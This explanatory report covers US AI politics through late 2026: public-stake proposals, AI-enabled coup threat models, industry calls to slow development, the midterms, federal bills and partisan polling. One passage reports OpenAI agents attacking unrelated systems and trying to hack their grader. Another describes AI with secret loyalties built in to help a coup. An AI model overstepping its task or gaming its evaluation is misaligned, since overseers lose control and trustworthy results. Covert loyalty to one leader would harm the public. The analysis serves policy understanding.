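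Half of the votes could let the board block a dangerous project, but the fund would also pay people more as AI companies became more profitable, giving the public a financial reason to tolerate risk. The argument for sharing the wealth would hold even if AI posed no existential risk. Sanders's separate proposal to ban superintelligence addresses that risk much more directly.

That may be why the idea of public stakes appealed to people who had little else in common with Sanders. Trump said the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, and that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman first suggested government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025. Later talks centered on companies handing over shares voluntarily. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, while Amodei suggested taxes that could finance a basic income.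 Sanders wanted more than a share of the money, and told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no".

Conservatives objected to that power. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* predicted that companies under a dominant government shareholder would spend their energy "placating politicians and ideologues", and pointed to losses at Amtrak, the public railroad. The Amtrak comparison is about waste, but a government that controls advanced AI could do far worse things than lose money.

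### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

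In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in by developers or other insiders, and a small group with exclusive access to capabilities such as superhuman planning or cyberattacks.

A head of state might start by automating ordinary government work for seemingly sensible reasons. AI would then write reports, analyze intelligence, monitor communications and control more and more military equipment. If those systems followed the leader's orders rather than the law, the leader would need fewer people who might object. By the time anyone gave an openly illegal order, AI might already have replaced the officials and soldiers who could have stopped it. The military would not have to be fully automated, since past coups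 have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 people in important positions, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If completely obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are invented, and real people do not decide independently, because an officer is more likely to join a coup that seems to be winning. But AI systems could still make a coup easier without being smarter than anyone, as long as they were capable enough to replace people who might have refused.

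This could make A, the harm from abuse of state power, as large as L, the harm from an AI catastrophe. A ruler who no longer needed human cooperation might be impossible to remove. Critics of Nick Bostrom's surveillance proposal feared a similar permanent tyranny under a world government, but here one country's leader could impose it at home.

Aschenbrenner's project would increase this danger because it would put the most capable AI under one chain of command. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, are also among the most useful to someone planning a coup. Amodei made this connection in a January 2026 essay that called for "bright red lines" against abuses by democratic governments to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

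Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help anyone seize power illegally, and to test the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But somebody has to decide which orders it refuses, and Hegseth complained that a private company had claimed part of that decision.

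### The same danger from companies

Someone outside government could also seize power. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to obey them personally, then sell those models to the army, the civil service and competing firms. Customers might find nothing wrong in ordinary tests, and an employee who noticed might keep quiet if the law did not protect whistleblowers. On this view, weak regulation shifts the danger of tyranny from the government to unelected company leaders.

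Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the concentration of power among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, they agree with Senator Sanders about the problem but reach a "vastly different conclusion" about the remedy. In 2023 they proposed publicly developed AI, which would leave more than one powerful developer in place.

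A coup by a president is easier to imagine today than a coup by a company, because a government already has an army, police and prisons, while a company would have to build its own force or take control of the state's. This difference shrinks as the military comes to depend on AI that a few companies supply, because control of the software could then become control of the weapons. There has never been an AI-enabled coup of either kind, so nobody can calculate which danger is greater.

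For someone who fears both existential risk from AI and state power, the amount of regulation matters less than whom it empowers. Independent audits, whistleblower protections and limits on how officials can use AI all add regulation, but they make it harder for any one person to control the technology. A single national project would make such control easier, even if its purpose was safety.

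## Autumn 2026: warnings from AI companies, the midterms and new federal bills

In September 2026 the leaders of four of the biggest AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast. If people disagreed about regulation mainly because they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, a warning from such well-informed sources should have made many politicians more willing to regulate. A few did change their minds, but most interpreted the warning to fit their existing views of government and technology companies. This is a rough test, because the midterm elections were less than two months away and gave politicians other reasons to change their positions.

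### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, responded that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

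Four days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, though he expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful.

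Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. He thought the second step would need government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

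Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could "greatly reduce the risk". In the decision rule, this means he had raised his estimates of both p, the probability of catastrophe, and r, the share of the risk that a slowdown would remove.

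This reversed his position from January, when he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. His views on state power had already changed by June, when Axios published *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call within hours, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. All four of the biggest laboratories, including Google's, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, so his support was not very surprising. Altman had opposed that pause, and in 2025 he had asked the Senate for regulation that would not slow the industry.

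### The replies

President Trump rejected the warning. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu (2026) pointed out in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the calls to slow down were by then coming from the heads of America's leading AI companies.

David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council on science and technology. His answer did not depend on how dangerous AI is. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies to agree not to create it (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel",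 and to any approval process that would replace product liability. He also doubted METR's independence.

The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed the next day that the companies could stop whenever they liked. He told CNN that the country had to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium", and he told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". He complained that the companies had no consensus on what the rules should be, and said Congress knew less about the technology than the companies did. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, drew the opposite conclusion from the same warning and wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

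### Can a worried company slow down alone?

Sacks's argument is more convincing for a smoker, who can quit without a law against cigarettes, than for an AI company, whose decision also depends on what its competitors do. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose two companies share the lead. If both race, each earns 10 points of profit and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If both slow down, neither gains on the other, so each still earns 10, and the risk falls to 5%. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and its rival earns 16, while the risk falls only to 9% because the rival keeps going. Each company counts one percentage point of risk as a loss of one point. The results for either company are:

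| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| **Company races** | 16 − 9 = 7 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up with 0, although each would have had 5 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

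Sacks could reply that people who really fear extinction should give risk far more weight than these companies do. If each percentage point of risk counted for 10 points instead of one, slowing down alone would be the better choice, at −86 compared with −90. This is a fair challenge to any executive who talks about extinction while racing. But it assumes that slowing down alone lowers the risk by one percentage point. If the rival is more careless and would raise the risk to 11% by taking the lead, slowing down alone gives −106, and greater fear makes the company keener to stay ahead. Amodei gives a version of this reason for building AI at all, since otherwise it may end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

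The real competition includes more than two companies. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join a pact. Meta could therefore gain ground on any companies that slowed down, as could developers in China. In a July statement that Vanderpool quotes on Substack, senior employees of several AI laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

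Johnson's own warning about China also weakens the argument. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* quotes him as rejecting a moratorium "because China will overlap us". If a compulsory slowdown would let China overtake the United States, a voluntary one of the same length by the leading American companies would too.

An agreement among the leaders could solve part of the problem, and Sacks told them to agree. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had conspired to slow improvements to their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite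 Amodei's remark that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it shows why a cautious company might want legal protection before making an agreement.

Sacks was right that companies could do some things without Congress. Anthropic, for example, needed no waiver to give evaluators access. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. His policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

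People who disagreed with Sacks about regulation shared his distrust of the companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the liberal Washington Monthly, also called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and thought regulation could change the incentives that made companies race. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson drew the opposite conclusion about regulation in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which he says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote with only a few edits from him. The column repeats the argument that compliance costs favor large companies over startups, and prefers liability because it grows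 with what a product does. Liability has the same weakness against extinction as it did when Josh Hawley proposed it in 2023.

The administration chose voluntary action over a law. On the morning of 29 September, Johnson said of AI guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary," according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). Later that day executives met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on safeguards run by the companies, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Zuckerberg, the executive least interested in a slowdown pact, helped write the accord. He started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in it, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".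 After the meeting Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported.

### The September proposals in Congress

Members of Congress who wanted to act disagreed about how much power the government needed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control," Casar told a conference in Washington on 15 September. Sanders and Steve Bannon both attended, according to *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026). The ban is mainly a response to the risk that humans will lose control of AI, unlike Sanders's plan for public ownership.

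John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked on a much narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Thune was therefore prepared to legislate about catastrophe, unlike the top Republican in the House. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Two Democratic senators made more modest requests. Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence, and Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

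The clearest convert was Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. His statement is what one would expect if fear of AI drives support for regulation. But Rogers was also running in a swing state as public unease about AI grew, and it is unclear how much that influenced him.

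| | Before September 2026 | During September 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Thought slowing AI was untenable, but wanted government able to block dangerous systems | Called for a slowdown with government support | His view of slowing down |
| Altman | Opposed the 2023 pause and, by 2025, rules that would slow the industry | Endorsed a slowdown without waiting for a law | His view of slowing down |
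| Musk | Signed the pause letter and backed SB 1047 | Endorsed a slowdown | Very little |
| Rogers | Trump ally | Wanted a slowdown so that government could catch up | Said Amodei had convinced him |
| Sacks | Thought the "doomer narratives" were wrong and opposed most rules | Told worried companies to slow themselves down | Very little |
| Sanders | Wanted to ban superintelligence | Wanted to ban superintelligence | Nothing |
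| Hawley | Wanted the government to test advanced models | Investigated existential risk | Very little |

The biggest reversals came from the people giving the warning, not its audience. Sacks's reply also shows why a warning can fail to change views on regulation. Someone who already suspects Anthropic of using fear to win favorable rules will see a more frightening essay as the same strategy. Among Democrats, the warnings produced urgency but no shared plan. Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority, and Jeffries called a meeting to discuss what to do.

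### Six factions and three sources of money

The companies' employees and investors were also spending heavily on the elections. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts participants in AI politics into six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. This grouping improves on the three factions Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described in 2023, which left no place for accelerationists. Three of Gage's groups funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

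| | Main donors | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (Tech Right) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $25 million | AI will bring abundance, regulation protects big companies and helps China, and one federal law should override state laws |
| Public First (AI Safety) | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules, with support from both parties |
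| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (AI Populists) | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | The problem is who controls AI, and politicians should pay a price for taking the industry's money |

AI Ethics had influence but spent no money on elections, and the Pragmatists worked on the text of bills. MAGA Populists mattered mostly as voters who opposed data centers and as Republican candidates whom both safety and industry groups courted.

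AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage, who cites a tracker run by the news site Transformer. The Tech Right accounted for $27.9 million and the other two factions together for $44.4 million, or 61%. The tracker labels the larger share "pro-safety", but some of it may have come from people who do not fear extinction. Populists could support the same candidates as Public First because they distrusted technology billionaires, even if they thought the technology was fairly safe.

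The donors' employers are also hard to place on one side. Brockman paid for a campaign against state AI laws, and Altman, his chief executive, endorsed slowing down a few weeks before the vote. These positions are compatible because Altman wanted the companies to slow down without waiting for legislation. But Brockman's funding of the campaign is hard to reconcile with the belief that regulation protects big companies, since he helps run one of the biggest.

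### What happened in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and, by Gage's count three days later, more than 40 House seats.

Leading the Future chose three competitive races and lost all of them, including the Senate race in South Carolina. It also won in a number of safe seats, and its candidate Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, won in Florida's 25th district. Public First's Democrats won, among them Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Most of its Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. Leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, the candidates Gage names did as follows:

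| | Democrats backed | Republicans backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Twelve of these 13 candidates were either Democrats who won or Republicans who lost. A candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than the network that had paid for the advertising. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Moskowitz, the Democrat, won with the Tech Right's money against a Republican backed by Public First.

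The populist groups spent money against ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so counting him twice gives 11 targets. It was a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without the advertising, all nine would lose about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). In an ordinary year, with even odds in each race, all nine would lose only about 0.2% of the time. These odds are invented, and the races were not independent, but the calculation shows how a Democratic wave can make a spending campaign look unbeatable. Campaign groups also tend to choose opponents they think they can beat.

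The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a swing towards his party can't explain his defeat. But one race is very little evidence. A better test would compare the Republicans these groups attacked with similar Republicans they left alone.

Rogers lost too. Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favors AI development and supports Republicans, had spent about $1 million to help him, even though he had called for a slowdown. Neither his defeat nor Wiener's victory in heavily Democratic San Francisco shows what voters thought of Rogers's new position or of SB 1047.

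### Votes on data centers

Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Left-wing and right-wing populists both opposed the Tech Right on this issue. Data centers were also an issue in South Carolina's Senate race, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won.

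These were votes on data centers, not on existential risk. A voter who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero may still oppose a data center nearby because of electricity bills, water, noise or land use. Moving the building to another county adds very little safety for a voter who fears superintelligence, because the same models can be trained there. In the decision rule, such a vote is mostly about H, the ordinary harms that a rule prevents, and r is close to zero. The 40 results also don't represent the whole country, because the measures came from places where residents cared enough to put the question on the ballot.

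The midterms showed that many voters were willing to use government power against the AI industry, including in places where Republicans usually win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two, and the answers don't show what worried voters.

### Three bills for a federal regulator

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared that month in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in the other powers they would give the government.

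| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

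The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a dangerous model, but companies would not have to meet federal safety standards before then. This makes it less demanding than the MONITOR Act in ordinary times, but it could also leave more to the judgment of whoever decides that a model is dangerous. Trahan had helped lead the June draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Her party's new proposals gave up much less to opponents of state laws. Greater fear of AI might explain the change, but so might the election, which strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position.

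The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest in controlling how companies develop AI. Its evaluators resemble the ones Amodei wanted, except that they would work for the government. Its limits on the growth of capabilities would also address the weakness in Sacks's argument, because they could bind every American developer, including those that would rather race. No company would have to risk an antitrust suit by agreeing on limits with its rivals. The law would not cover developers in China, so people who mainly fear a Chinese lead could still expect it to make things worse.

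All three proposals would place the new regulator in a department that answers to the president. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and his administration had already tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its market over a contract dispute. A Democrat who generally trusts federal agencies may still hesitate to give this administration the power to block a model. The chance that officials abuse their powers, q in the decision rule, depends on who holds office.

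Trump can also veto any of these bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. That is well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

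## 2021 to 2026: what Democratic and Republican voters believe

Elections are weak evidence of what voters think about existential risk, and opinion polls are better. In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By the fall of 2026 Democrats were more worried, although most people in both parties saw at least a moderate risk and wanted more regulation. Voters in the two parties also switched positions on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI.

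A partisan gap is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who do, in percentage points. A positive gap means Democrats are more likely to give the answer. Some pollsters group people by presidential vote instead of party, which leaves out nonvoters.

### How Democrats became the more worried party

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans were the more concerned party until June 2025, when the gap closed. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

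Donald Trump's return to office might explain some of the rise in Democrats' concern, but not all of it, because their concern had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely reason for that earlier increase.

Pew's question is about daily life, so people may have been thinking of jobs or privacy, but polls about humanity's survival also show a reversal. In May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity, as Daily Maverick (2023) reported. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The two polls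 asked different questions, so the exact match in the figures is a coincidence.

The polling company YouGov provides a closer comparison over time, though by ideology instead of party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

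YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. These answers are not estimates of p(doom). Someone who puts the probability at 1% could reasonably be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad, while someone who puts it at 20% might try not to think about it.

Democrats were already more worried than Republicans before the September warnings from AI companies, though the warnings may have added to liberals' worry. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

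### Gaps of 10 and 24 points in the same month

Answers to Politico's question about the destruction of humanity had a partisan gap of 10 points. Less than a week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a gap of 24 points, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". The pollsters asked about different things and counted the answers differently, and opinion probably did not change that much in that time.

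Politico's 70% and 60% include everyone who described the risk as moderate, significant or almost certain, while YouGov's figures include only those who chose "very serious". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, shows how much the cutoff can affect the gap between the parties. In that poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding the 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans who answered "somewhat concerned" to the same question raises the totals to 89% and 78% and cuts the gap to 11 points.

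An even lower cutoff can make the gap almost disappear. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Its summary calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". That may be true, but a question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't reveal much disagreement.

However, the cutoff is only part of the explanation, because a stricter cutoff does not always widen the partisan gap. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose Politico's strongest answer, that the destruction of humanity is "almost certain". About 17% of Americans gave that answer.

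The subject of the question probably matters too. "Risks" can include unemployment, which worries Democrats more than Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In terms of the decision rule, YouGov's question covers both ordinary harms (H) and the probability of catastrophe (p), while Politico's covers only catastrophe. A pollster could separate the two effects by giving each question to a random half of the same sample, with the same answer choices.

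Even people who fear for humanity may not be thinking of AI that escapes human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

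### Why trust in the government changed sides

The clearest reversal is in trust in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares two surveys on this question. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do this. In February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The Democratic share went from 16 points below the Republican share to 13 points above it.

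The likely cause is the change of president. A simple calculation shows how well it fits. Suppose that people's distrust rises by f points when the other party's president replaces their own, and falls by the same amount when the reverse happens. Suppose also that everybody's distrust rose by d points between the two surveys for other reasons. Then

Democrats: d + f = 74 − 54 = 20

Republicans: d − f = 61 − 70 = −9

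This gives d = 5.5 and f = 14.5. Two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so finding one proves nothing by itself. If the president's party were the only thing that separated Democrats from Republicans, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence under Trump would equal the share of Republicans who lacked it under Biden plus the general rise of 5.5 points, or 75.5%. Pew found 74%. The same reasoning predicts 59.5% for Republicans under Trump, and Pew found 61%. Averaged over the two surveys, 64% of Democrats and 65.5% of Republicans lacked confidence. The traditional difference between a party that trusts government and one that doesn't is almost absent on this question.

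Democrats may also have been reacting to Trump's actions, not just his party. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI and tried to stop states from regulating AI, which gives supporters of regulation in either party good reason to doubt that his government will regulate effectively. The timing suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When Pew asked a similar question in March 2025, two months after Trump took office and before the efforts to stop state laws, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans already had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an even less likely cause, because Pew finished its 2026 interviews four days before Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

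Two other explanations have little to do with AI. Democrats may have lost confidence in the federal government generally, and their answers about AI may reflect that. Some people may also have changed parties. If distrustful Republicans became Democrats, both parties' averages would move without anyone changing their mind about regulation, though this could hardly produce a 29-point swing by itself.

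Democrats have not turned against regulation, and voters in both parties seem to trust regulators whose politics they like. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

Pew asked whether the government would regulate effectively. In the decision rule, this is closer to whether a rule works (r) than to whether officials abuse it (q). Pew would have counted a Democrat who thought the government would do too little together with a Republican who thought it would do too much.

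### Trust in AI companies

Trust in companies also became partisan. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%. This shift is harder to attribute to the change of president alone, because the president does not run the companies. But many technology executives had moved closer to Trump, and his administration promoted their industry.

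The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, shows a similar change. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but Axios reported in 2026 that the difference had grown to 12 points. It also grew for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a difference of 1 point despite its dispute with the administration, so Republican voters evidently did not adopt the president's opinion of every AI company. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

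Neither party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% thought Republicans would. In September, a poll by The Associated Press and the research organization NORC let people answer "neither", and 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

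### What voters want the government to do

Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation of AI, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which both parties overwhelmingly put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Since a progressive group and a conservative news channel found much the same thing, the general result probably does not depend on who asked.

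The table brings the main results together. The Politico and Reuters/Ipsos rows compare presidential voters, and the others compare parties.

| Date | Poll and sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Danger* | | | | | |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humanity | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| June 2025 | Pew, 5,023 adults | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
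| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,397 adults | "Very concerned" about AI | 49% | 28% | +21 |
| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults | At least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| September 2026 | YouGov, US adults | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| *Policy* | | | | | |
| February to March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
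| May 2026 | Fox News, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | "Extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | About 80% | Small |
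| October 2026 | Navigator Research, Americans | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| *Trust* | | | | | |
| 2024 | Pew Research Center, US adults | "Not too much or no confidence" in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center, US adults | The same | 74% | 61% | +13 |

The policy results depend on wording as much as the danger results do. The gap between the parties was 13 points when Navigator asked whether people wanted more regulation, and 24 points when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little. Annenberg's question is partly about Trump, because people answering it are judging the administration in power. A Republican who wants more regulation may hesitate to say that a Republican government has failed to provide it.

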